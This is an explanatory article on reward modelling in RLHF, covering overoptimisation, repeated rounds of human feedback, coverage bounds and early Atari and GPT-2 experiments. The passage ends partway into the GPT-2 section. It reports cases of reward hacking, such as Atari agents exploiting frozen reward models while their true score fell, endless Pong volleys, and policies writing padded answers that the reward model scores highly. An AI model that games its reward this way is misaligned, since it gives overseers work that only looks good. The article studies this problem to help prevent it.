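# Repeated rounds of human feedback in reward modelling: do they keep the reward model in agreement with experts?

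## Why does a reward model stop matching human judgement during training?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's opinions of its answers. People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model, called the policy, then trains on the reward model's scores. This saves labour, since a training run can need scores for hundreds of thousands of answers. But the reward model learns from answers that existed before training began, and training changes the policy's answers, so the scores can stop matching what people would choose. A common remedy is to gather new judgements on the current policy's answers, refit the reward model and train again.

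### Comparisons, scores and a penalty

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) was an early application of the method to language models. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used it to train models that summarise Reddit posts. The standard account of the pipeline comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. They started from a language model that had already learned to imitate human-written answers. About 40 contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. The researchers split these rankings into pairs and fitted a reward model to the pairs. Finally, they trained the policy by reinforcement learning, with the reward model's score as the reward.

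The reward model turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, r. To connect that number to human choices, researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If answer A scores 1.5 and answer B scores 0.5, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%, that a person chooses A. A difference of 2 gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. It is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B, so a choice that the model gave a low probability changes the scores more. Adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, because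 the formula uses only the difference between scores.

In the last step the policy does not train on r alone. Stiennon and colleagues, like most who followed them, subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy under training, π₀ the starting policy and β the weight of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and π is twenty times as likely as π₀ to give an answer, the penalty is 0.1 × log 20, or 0.3, which lowers a score of 1.5 to 1.2. The average log-ratio over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, which measures in nats how far the policy has moved from π₀.

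Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those the reward model saw in training. The penalty's weight can be tiny. Researchers at Anthropic set it to 0.001 in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The divergence in their runs typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty typically lowered the average score by less than 0.1, and they suspected they could have done without it.

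### Distribution shift and overoptimisation

A reward model is trained on a sample of answers, most of which usually come from the starting policy or something close to it. Training then changes the policy, so the reward model has to score answers that differ from the ones it learned from. This difference is called distribution shift. In many applications of machine learning, the shift happens because the world changes, but in RLHF the training itself causes it. The policy moves towards answers that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

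Training can make a rare error in the reward model common. The policy that exactly maximises the penalised reward gives each answer its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the total is one. Suppose one kind of answer makes up 1% of what the starting policy writes, is no better than the rest, and gets a score 2 points too high from the reward model. Its share grows to about 36% with β at 0.5, and to more than 99% with β at 0.2. A test on pairs from the starting policy would barely show this error, because only about 2% of those pairs contain such an answer.

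In practice, reward models often go wrong in mundane ways, by favouring superficial features of an answer. In a case study from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), the reward model had learned to give high scores to answers that contained apologies. Length is the classic example. Stiennon and colleagues had people edit summaries to improve them. When the improvement also made the summary shorter, human judges chose the edited version about 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher less than two-thirds of the time.

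Overoptimisation occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes it from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimised policy earns higher scores on new prompts as well as old ones, but the score no longer tracks what people want. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

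Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against one reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and asked human raters to compare the resulting summaries with ones written by people. Light training improved the summaries. With more training, the raters' preference for them fell below the reward model's prediction, and with the most training, the model's scores were anti-correlated with the raters' choices. The worst summaries were long and full of odd mannerisms, though they still conveyed the rough gist of the post.

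### The gold-reward experiments

Every point on a curve like that requires many human comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced people with a fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward model. Its scores stood in for true human preference. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of these labels. They then optimised against a proxy in a single round, with no new labels, and tracked the gold score throughout.

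They optimised by reinforcement learning and also by best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy as it is, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Under both methods the proxy score climbed while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gold score under best-of-n sampling followed

gold score = d · (a − b·d)

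with a and b fitted to the data. The peak lies at d = a/2b, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. For reinforcement learning the best fit was d · (a − b · log d). Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, which is better evidence than a good fit to points already known.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When a small proxy chose among 10 answers, it picked "A sponge". Among 100 answers, it picked a muddled sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 instead of 0.23 but a gold score of −0.34 instead of 0.48. Single prompts are noisy, though, and the clean rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts. Among 30,000 answers to the riddle, the proxy picked a sentence about potholes, which had a higher gold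 score than "A sponge".

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers outside the reward model's training distribution, where features such as length may no longer track quality as they did in the old answers. They reason that random noise alone would not cause a fall. If the reward model's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a higher score would still raise the gold score, by half a point per point if the two variances were equal. They did not isolate the cause experimentally, but if they are right, labelling the new answers should help more than adding labels to the old ones.

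In the same experiments, larger proxies gave higher gold scores and a smaller b. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many different labels helped substantially, while training on the same labels four times gained nothing. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence. The KL penalty stopped the policy at a smaller divergence but did not raise the gold score at a given divergence. The authors warned that this finding might depend on their training settings.

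Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, rebuilt the set-up with open models and reproduced the rise and fall in gold score. In one version, they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. A KL penalty could prevent the fall in that version, but only at a weight that considerably lowered the final gold score.

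*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the newest work in this line, examines how the peak depends on the amount of data, which Gao and colleagues could not describe cleanly. The experiments used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold gain grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If this law held exactly, the five-hundredfold increase in labels across that range would raise the peak by about 40%. The fits clearly exclude growth in proportion to the data or to its square root, but for the smallest proxy they cannot distinguish the new law from a plain logarithm. The theory also implies that the amount a policy can usefully diverge from its starting point grows only with the logarithm of the data. All the answers came from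 the starting policy, so the law describes the gain from adding more labels of the same kind. The paper leaves labels collected adaptively to future work.

### How to tell whether a reward model still agrees with people

A gold score is available only in simulations. Elsewhere, the most common substitute is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer the human preferred. Random guessing would score 50%, and disagreement between people keeps any model from reaching 100%. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into groups and found that reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters whose data they had trained on and 69.6% of those made by other raters. The raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

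A reward model can, however, beat the agreement rate between raters without having any insight that the raters lack. If 80% of raters would choose the same answer on every pair, two raters picked at random agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a model that always picks the majority's answer matches a random rater 80% of the time.

The accuracy a reward model can reach also changes as the policy improves, because it depends on how often human raters agree with each other. In the summarisation experiments of Stiennon and colleagues, the larger reward model matched individual raters on 69.7% of pairs written by the supervised model and on 62.3% of pairs written by the policy after reinforcement learning. Agreement between raters also dropped, from 70.8% to 60.4%, with a standard error of about 6 points on the second figure, so the fall in accuracy does not by itself show that the reward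 model failed on unfamiliar answers. People have trouble choosing between two good answers from the same policy. Interpreting a fall in accuracy from one policy to the next therefore requires measuring human agreement on the same pairs.

Using new pairs matters even more. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the reward-model generalisation gap as the difference between how well a reward model predicts on the answers it was trained on and how well it predicts on the optimised policy's answers. High accuracy on old data does not show how large that gap is. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that reward models that reason before they judge consistently beat answer-only versions on validation tasks, but that this advantage shrank or reversed once policies were trained against them.

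Accuracy on old data can still help in choosing between reward models before training, though it doesn't show when the chosen model will fail. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) cites work from 2025 in which accuracy on human preferences predicted the outcome of RLHF better than other proxy metrics did. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence of the same sort, as proxy reward models with equal validation loss were about equally robust to optimisation.

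Calibration is a stricter test than accuracy. If a reward model gives A a 73% chance against B, people should choose A in about 73% of such pairs. This matters because reinforcement learning uses the size of the scores as well as their order. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found that reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated on held-out pairs, but less accurate on pairs where both answers scored highly. Training moves the policy toward such high-scoring answers. The paper also used a stand-in for the gold score. It split the comparisons into halves, trained a reward model on each, then trained policies against the first model and scored them with the second. The two models' scores agreed early in training, but later the second model's scores were lower. Agreement between two such models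 is weaker evidence than disagreement, because reward models built from similar data can share a fault.

The most direct check is to show people answers from two policies and count which they prefer. This win rate measures the policy. For example, Ouyang and colleagues reported that raters preferred their largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 85% of the time. Comparing the win rate with the one the reward model predicts also tests the reward model. If the scores have risen by about 1 point, people should prefer the new answers roughly 73% of the time. If they do so only 55% of the time, part of the rise does not reflect an improvement in human judgement of the answers.

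### Raters and expert graders

All of these checks use somebody's judgement as the standard, usually that of the same sort of people who supplied the labels. A rater is a person, typically a paid crowdworker or a user, whose judgements train the reward model. An expert grader is a person whose judgement is the intended standard, such as a physician reading medical answers or the researcher who wrote the labelling guidelines. A reward model can come to agree more with raters without agreeing any more with expert graders.

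Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their raters and researchers. In early projects, raters and researchers agreed on about 63% to 77% of comparisons. Anthropic's crowdworkers, who were not expected to check facts, often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. A reward model that learned this preference would score well on pairwise accuracy and calibration, and the policy trained on it would win comparisons judged by the same crowdworkers, but anyone who clicked the links would mark it down. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) also point out in *RLHF Deciphered* that the people who judge a finished model may not be those whose feedback trained the reward model, so the reward used in training can differ from the one applied in evaluation.

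Gao and colleagues named as the main limitation of their method that it captures only the mismatch between a reward model and its labels. It leaves out the mismatch between the labels and what people intend, as when a rater picks an answer that only appears to do what was asked. This second mismatch cannot arise in a gold-reward simulation, because the gold model both supplies the labels and is the standard against which the reward model is judged.

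## How does a round of fresh feedback work, and why should it correct the reward model?

If researchers fit a reward model only once, it has few or no labels for the kinds of answer that later training makes common. The repeated form of RLHF supplies those labels by moving the collection of comparisons inside the training loop. One round goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample two answers to each from the current policy.
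2. Ask a rater which answer in each pair is better.
3. Add the new comparisons to those from earlier rounds.
4. Refit the reward model to the combined data.
5. Train the policy against the refitted reward model, with the KL penalty, and go back to step 1.

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) sets this out as a formal procedure, with a fixed number of comparisons per round and, optionally, older data to start from. The procedure returns the policy that does best on a validation set, which may not be the last one, because the theory guarantees only that some round will produce a good policy.

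### What the designer has to choose

Two answers from the same policy can be nearly identical, and comparing them gives the reward model little to learn from. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), a practical guide to running the loop with open models, describes several ways to vary the sampling. Anthropic's team took the two answers from versions of the policy saved at different stages of training. Meta's Llama 2 chat model team also changed the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Another option is best-of-n sampling against the current reward model. That widens the search only a little, because the resulting policy lies at most log n − (n − 1)/n nats from the original, or about 1.2 nats when n is 8.

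The designer also chooses the number of comparisons per round, the number of rounds, whether the old comparisons stay in the training set, and which policy each round's training starts from. Anthropic's team went back to the initial policy every time, while Dong and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, which halved their training time.

A less obvious setting is which policy the KL penalty measures distance from. Xiong and colleagues always measure from the original starting policy. Some other methods measure from the previous round's policy, which keeps each step small but lets the steps add up. If optimisation were exact and the reward model stayed the same, five such rounds with β at 0.5 would end at the same policy as one round with β at 0.1.

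### A padded answer, and then a curt one

Suppose that, for a certain sort of question, 85% of the starting policy's answers are good (A), 10% are padded (C) and 5% are curt (D). The padded answers convey the same thing as the good ones at twice the length, and the curt ones leave out something the reader needs. The reward model overrates length, so it scores C one point above A and D one point below A. It therefore predicts that people will choose C over A 73% of the time. Training against these scores with β at 0.5 raises the share of C to 46% and cuts D to 0.4%.

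Now the researchers sample 200 pairs from this new policy. About 100 of them set A against C, and in those 100 the raters choose C only 20 times. The score difference that best fits this result is the one for which the Bradley-Terry formula gives 20%:

r(C) − r(A) = log(0.20 / 0.80) = −1.39

The refit moves C from 1 point above A to 1.39 points below it, and the average loss on these comparisons drops from 1.11 to 0.50. A hundred comparisons leave an uncertainty of about 8 percentage points either way, which still puts C between 0.9 and 2.0 points below A. When the policy trains against the new scores, the share of C falls to about 0.7%.

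A real refit is messier because a reward model computes all its scores from the same parameters, so changing one score changes others. Old comparisons that the longer answer rightly won will pull C's score back up. The correction can also spread too far. Suppose the model fits the 80 wins for the shorter answer by scoring short answers higher in general, which puts D one point above A. The new labels don't prevent this, because only about two of the 400 sampled answers were of kind D. Retraining then raises D from 0.4% of answers to 30%.

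If people would choose D over A only 30% of the time, a second round of comparisons will reveal it. D's score then drops to 0.85 below A's, and its share of the policy's answers falls to about 1%. The first round could not have made this correction, because the policy rarely wrote answers like D at the time.

### Three meanings of "online"

In the example, the correction came from the 80 comparisons in which a person chose A. The old reward model would have ranked C first in all of the same pairs. Researchers still use "online" both when people compare the new responses and when the old reward model does, as well as for a third arrangement.

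Strictly, fresh feedback means new human labels on the current policy's answers. Xiong and colleagues use "online" only for this case, in which researchers can ask people for new labels during training.

*RLHF Workflow* uses the word more loosely. Human feedback was too expensive for an open project, so Dong and colleagues trained a reward model on a mixture of public preference datasets and then froze it. In each of three rounds, the current policy wrote several answers to each of 20,000 prompts, and the answers that the frozen model scored highest and lowest formed a pair. They trained the policy on these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy to favour the preferred answers without fitting a separate reward model. Only the answers were new in each round. This can still improve the policy. Dong and colleagues conjecture that a reward model generalises better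 than a policy does, so the policy can learn from its scores on new answers. But these labels cannot correct the reward model, because they come from its own scores. Replacing the frozen model with an AI judge would add a second source of labels, but no new evidence about what people prefer.

Papers can even use opposite terms for the same procedure. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) calls ordinary reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model "online" because the policy keeps producing new answers. Xiong and colleagues call it "offline" because it collects no human feedback after training begins. A reader who sees that online methods beat offline ones therefore needs to check where the labels came from.

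The remaining meaning is training on users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up, a request for another answer or a decision to keep chatting. These reactions do bring in new human information about current answers. Unlike in step 2 of the loop, a user normally sees one answer instead of two and reacts to it for their own reasons, without labelling guidelines.

### The error bound

The case for sampling from the current policy rests on a short piece of algebra. Let μ be the policy that wrote the labelled answers and π the policy after further training. Write err(y) for the size of the reward model's error on answer y, and e for its average over answers from μ. If π makes no answer more than c times as likely as μ did, then

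average error under π = Σ π(y) · err(y) ≤ Σ c · μ(y) · err(y) = c · e

Song and colleagues measure coverage, meaning how well the labelled answers represent the new policy's answers, by the largest ratio π(y)/μ(y), called c. A small average error on the labelled answers guarantees a small average error on the new policy's answers only if c is also small.

The padded-answer example comes close to this limit. Measured relative to A, the old reward model was wrong by 2.39 points on C and by 0.15 on D. Its average error over the starting policy's answers was 0.25. Training made C 4.6 times as likely, so the limit on the average error under the new policy is 1.14. The actual figure is 1.11.

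Sampling the next labels from the new policy brings c back to 1, because μ and π are then the same. After the refit, the average error on that policy's answers is below 0.01, because only D's score is still wrong. The next period of training raises c again by making D 71 times as likely, and the average error climbs back to 0.56. Shorter periods of training between rounds of labelling would keep c smaller but require more rounds.

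The KL penalty protects less here than one might expect, because it limits the average log-ratio, not the largest ratio. Song and colleagues point out that the error can grow exponentially even when the divergence is bounded. With a divergence of 1 nat, an answer that the new policy gives 10% of the time could have become about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as likely.

For complete answers from a language model, the ratios are enormous. Dong and colleagues cite Anthropic's early assistant, for which the average ratio between the trained and starting policies exceeded e²⁵, about 72 billion. Multiplying any plausible error by such a number gives a bound too large to be informative. The argument is still useful when applied to kinds of answer, as in the example, instead of exact strings of words. A reward model can learn to give padded answers lower scores without having seen every padded sentence. This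 version of the argument requires the model's errors to be similar within each kind, and nobody can list the kinds in advance.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes how coverage can improve as the loop runs. In its analysis, if a method always samples from a fixed reference policy, its error shrinks only with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. A method that samples from its current policy can use its first batch to move to a policy with better coverage, which makes the next batch more informative. The analysis concerns DPO, which has no separate reward model. It also requires the first batch to be large enough to contain some information about the best policy, and poorer initial coverage requires a larger batch.

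### DAgger

Robotics researchers had met a similar problem more than a decade earlier in imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) studied tasks such as steering a car in a racing game. A program trained only on an expert's driving has no examples of what to do at the edge of the road, so when a small mistake takes it there, it makes more mistakes.

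If the program errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, the expected number of mistakes over T steps can reach about T²ε when the program is driving. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, that is up to about 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if mistakes did not compound.

Their algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), lets the program drive while the expert says what they would have done in each situation. It adds these labels to the earlier ones, retrains the program on all of them and repeats. Ross and colleagues proved that after enough rounds, at least one program in the sequence has an extra loss that grows as uTε instead of T²ε. Here ε is the error of the best single program on all the situations gathered so far, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the loss if the expert takes over afterwards. The improvement is large when mistakes are easy to recover from,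 because u is then small, but it disappears when u is as large as T, which can happen if one mistake ruins the rest of the run.

RLHF follows the same loop as DAgger. It collects labels on what the current policy produces, adds them to the old ones and refits the reward model. The analogy is only partial, however. DAgger's expert supplies the correct action, and the program trains on it directly. In RLHF, raters only choose between two answers. Their choices train the reward model, and a separate reinforcement learning step optimises the policy against it. DAgger's program drifts into unfamiliar situations by accident, whereas reinforcement learning moves the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates. The DAgger theorem also assumes that the person giving the labels is the expert whose behaviour is the goal, and whether this holds for paid raters is an open question.

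### Updating an incomplete objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied repeated correction in a more abstract setting. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but can give a robot an objective that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. They proved that a robot pursuing a fixed, incomplete objective eventually makes the person arbitrarily worse off if extreme trade-offs are always either impossible or undesirable and some omitted attribute can fall low enough.

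Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four values cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16, and no value can fall below zero. If the objective mentions only revenue and engagement, the total first rises, reaching 20 when all four stand at 5. It then falls to about 14, with revenue and engagement at 7.1 and the other two at zero. The objective worked at first because revenue and engagement were low, but it became wrong once the system had raised them enough.

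Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that letting a person look at the world at regular intervals and change the robot's objective does not by itself guarantee a good result. In the worst case, the robot destroys a great deal of an attribute the objective omits, for a tiny gain in one it includes, before the person can react. The only safe choice is then to switch the robot off immediately. Updates can help if the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces omitted attributes only as far as the included ones require. With such a robot, every step is an improvement if each new objective includes the attributes that matter most at that moment and the robot changes the world slowly compared with the interval between updates. Updating stops helping when the most important attributes, including at least one that the objective omits, matter equally at the margin. That point may not be the best one,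 and the proof that repeated updates reach the optimum also requires the robot to leave omitted attributes untouched.

The condition on speed is consistent with the error bound, which also implies that corrections have to arrive before the system has moved too far from where someone last checked it. The model also assumes more favourable conditions than RLHF provides, since its human can see the state of the world and knows which attributes matter most.

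In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth questions how much the theorem about fixed objectives explains. It guarantees harm only if the unmentioned attributes can fall far enough. In one of his examples they cannot, and pursuing the incomplete objective leaves the person slightly better off than at the start. The theorem's main condition also excludes any scale of value with a lowest point, although overoptimisation can plainly happen on such a scale. Most importantly for reward models, Neth notes that the theorem's model covers only objectives that leave something out. A reward model takes the whole answer as input, and it overrates padding because it gives length the wrong weight, not because it ignores some other attribute.

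*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to objectives that respond to every attribute, and found conditions under which some of these are still catastrophic when a powerful enough system pursues them. In another of the paper's models, the world has a finite number of states, and an objective can be catastrophic while being wrong about only one. For example, if a railway junction has four possible settings, an objective can rate three of them correctly and still give its highest score to the one in which two trains collide. These results show that such objectives exist, but they don't show that training is likely to produce one. They explain why a low average error does little to ensure safety under strong optimisation, and why Cross and colleagues favour limiting how hard a system optimises instead of relying only on training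 before deployment.

### What the guarantees for preference learning assume

Xiong and colleagues proved, in the strongest form of their result, that at least one round of the loop produces a policy within ε of the best achievable, where quality means true reward minus the KL penalty. The number of labels needed grows as d²/ε², where d is the number of features that determine the reward, so halving ε takes about four times as many labels. Wide gaps in score also increase the number of labels needed, because near-unanimous choices give little information about the size of a gap. If scores can range from −3 to 3 instead of −1 to 1, the formula gives about 19 times as many labels. The number of rounds needed grows slightly faster than d, whereas practical projects may run only a few.

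The proof assumes that a true reward exists and that each label is drawn at random with the probabilities the Bradley-Terry formula gives for that reward. It also assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward exactly, as a weighted sum of known features, and that the policy step finds the exact optimum for any reward it is given. The comparisons must also cover the relevant answers. One version of the procedure relies on older data for this coverage. That data must already be informative about how the best policy differs from a reference policy, and it must be comparable in size to the new data. Xiong and colleagues consider the size requirement realistic, since Meta's Llama 2 project used 1.5 million public comparisons and 1.4 million new ones. The other version doesn't need such data, but it has to sample answers about which the reward model is most uncertain.

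The Bradley-Terry assumption is doubtful for groups of people. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, note that the formula requires preferences to be transitive, meaning that if people prefer A to B and B to C, they must prefer A to C. Suppose one third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this, and the best fit gives all three answers the same score, however many rounds of labels are collected. Ye and colleagues also cite the roughly 70% accuracy of practical reward models as a sign that the formula fits badly. This is weak evidence, because disagreement between raters would limit accuracy even if the formula fit well.

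They have better evidence that a single score per answer loses information. They trained two judges from the same base model on the same data. One scored each answer separately, and the other read both answers together and predicted which would win. On a public benchmark, the two did about equally well on chat, but on reasoning tasks the judge that read both answers was right 94.8% of the time, compared with 87.8% for the judge that scored them separately. Circular preferences are an unlikely cause, since mathematics and coding problems mostly have right answers. It may simply be easier to spot an error when the other answer is there to compare. Either way, a reward model may be unable to represent what the labels contain, and fresh labels would not fix that.

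Coverage is in doubt because language models have too many possible answers, a problem already visible in the error bound. Ye and colleagues measured an average divergence of 456 nats between two of Google's small Gemma models and concluded that realistic coverage coefficients are probably extremely large. That figure compares two separately trained models of different sizes, so it overstates how far a policy moves in one round, but the ratio of e²⁵ comes from an actual training run. Deliberate exploration would remove the need for good coverage at the start, but it requires knowing where the reward model is uncertain, and Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that there is no exact formula for this with neural networks. Designers instead use rough substitutes, such as disagreement among several reward models or the variations in sampling described above, and the theorem does not cover those.

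The assumption about who supplies the labels is the hardest to check using only the data from the feedback rounds. Ye and colleagues mention that raters may be unrepresentative, or may make mistakes because they lack time, attention or care. If the raters in the padded-answer example had shared the reward model's bias and chosen C in 73 of the 100 comparisons, the refit would have left C one point above A, and the fresh data would have appeared to confirm the score.

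## What did the first comparisons of one-off and repeated feedback find?

The theory gives reasons to expect fresh labels to correct a reward model, but its assumptions may not hold for real models and raters. Between 2017 and 2019, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published three papers that compared policies trained with and without fresh labels. The first two used simulated robots and video games, and the third used the language model GPT-2.

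### Simulated robots and Atari games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games without showing them the true reward. A judge watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and picked the better clip in each pair. The reward model scored every moment of play, and the Bradley-Terry formula compared the two clips' total scores. Labelling, refitting the reward model and training the policy ran at the same time.

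In many of the experiments, the judge was a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. With 700 of these simulated labels, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Normally a quarter of the 700 labels were for clips from an untrained policy that moved at random, and the rest were collected throughout training at a gradually falling rate. On Atari, the first 500 of 5,500 labels were for clips from the untrained policy. The Atari reward model used only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new ones would carry enough weight.

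Christiano and colleagues changed parts of their method one at a time to find out which mattered. In one variant, they collected all the simulated labels at the start of training, 700 for each robot task and 5,000 for each Atari game. Agents trained this way performed poorly, in results averaged over five runs for the robot tasks and three for Atari. The researchers attributed this to the reward model learning only part of the true reward, and said that maximising this part could lead to bizarre behaviour.

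The paper's example was Pong, in which each player tries to hit a ball past the other's paddle. The agent trained on early labels sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots. The paper does not explain this further, but the origin of the labels suggests a cause. A player that moves at random loses nearly every point, so its clips contain many lost points and very few won ones. A reward model fitted to such clips can learn that losing a point is bad without learning that winning one is good. An endless volley then earns as much predicted reward as any other play. Clips from a later agent that could return the ball would have included some winning shots.

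It is hard to tell how general the effect was. Pong is the only failure Christiano and colleagues describe, and they published a separate learning curve for each task, with no overall measure. They still concluded that human feedback should in general be "intertwined with RL learning" instead of collected once. The test was also severe, because raters gave the early labels to the behaviour of agents that could not play at all, whereas a language model in RLHF can usually write reasonable answers before feedback begins.

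Timing may also have mattered in the runs with human judges. On most games, human labels worked about as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. Christiano and colleagues suggested mistakes, inconsistency between contractors and uneven rates of work as possible reasons for the shortfall. Uneven work can concentrate the labels on a narrow range of play. They attributed one robot's irregular progress to a contractor who had departed from the usual labelling schedule.

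### Atari agents with a frozen reward model

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested whether a good reward model still needs new labels. Each agent first imitated recordings of an expert playing one of nine Atari games, then trained for 50 million steps, split into 500 iterations. After each iteration, an annotator, usually a program, compared new clips. The reward model then trained further on all the labels collected so far, a total of 6,800 by the end.

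The researchers then took the finished reward model from the best run on each game, froze it and trained a new agent against it from scratch. Although this agent had a fully trained reward model from the beginning, it did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model was still changing, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these three games, the learned reward rose sharply while the true score plummeted.

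Unlike in the Pong example, a shortage of labels on competent play is unlikely to explain these failures, because the frozen model had learned from thousands of comparisons spread over a whole training run. But it had no labels on the new agent's behaviour. Agents whose reward model kept being updated also found loopholes, and their true scores sometimes fell for a while as the learned reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors. Once an exploit became common, though, clips of it reached the annotator, and the reward model could learn to score it lower. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen.

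They also checked how well the learned reward matched the true one by plotting the two against each other for each game, summed over stretches of 25 steps (1.7 seconds) and 1,000 steps (just over a minute). The dots would lie on a straight line if the two rewards differed only in scale and starting point. With simulated labels, the match was reasonably good in most games, especially over the longer stretches.

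A good match on these plots did not guarantee that a reward model was safe to freeze. In Montezuma's Revenge, Ibarz and colleagues judged that simulated labels had successfully taught the reward, yet a new agent exploited the frozen model. The plots showed play by an agent that had trained alongside the reward model, and the new agent could behave differently. Slightly mistimed rewards may also have contributed, since they note that agents can exploit them. For example, if a reward model gives a reward just before the agent picks up a key, the agent might repeatedly approach the key and retreat.

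The loss on the training labels was no better at predicting whether agents would exploit the reward model. Its minimum depends on the number of ties, because a pair that the annotator marks as equal has a loss of at least 0.69 whatever the scores. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the loss stayed fairly close to its minimum, but new agents exploited both frozen models. In the racing game Enduro, the loss was more than four times the minimum, yet the agent learned to play well. Enduro awards points continuously, so the reward model missed many tiny differences between similar clips but still learned to give crashes lower scores.

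Some runs used human annotators, who labelled new clips about every six hours. New labels did not help where the annotators wanted something other than a high score. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down deaths, which the game does not penalise, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they prioritised hitting the ball, so the agent sometimes gained by losing the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. Between 5% and 10% of the human labels were also mistaken. Simulated errors at that rate did little harm in most games but considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

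*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda published the same month, used the frozen-model result as its example of an agent gaming a reward model. It pointed out that a reward model has to be accurate about situations the agent has never visited, both to encourage good behaviour the agent has not tried and to discourage bad behaviour. Better reward models could in principle solve the problem, but whether they would in practice was, according to the agenda, "arguably one of the biggest open questions".

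### Renewed labels for GPT-2

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* extended the comparison to text, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters trained on four tasks. In two of them, the model continued a passage from a book, one in a cheerful style and the other in a vividly descriptive style. In the other two, it summarised Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Raters chose the best of four answers each time.

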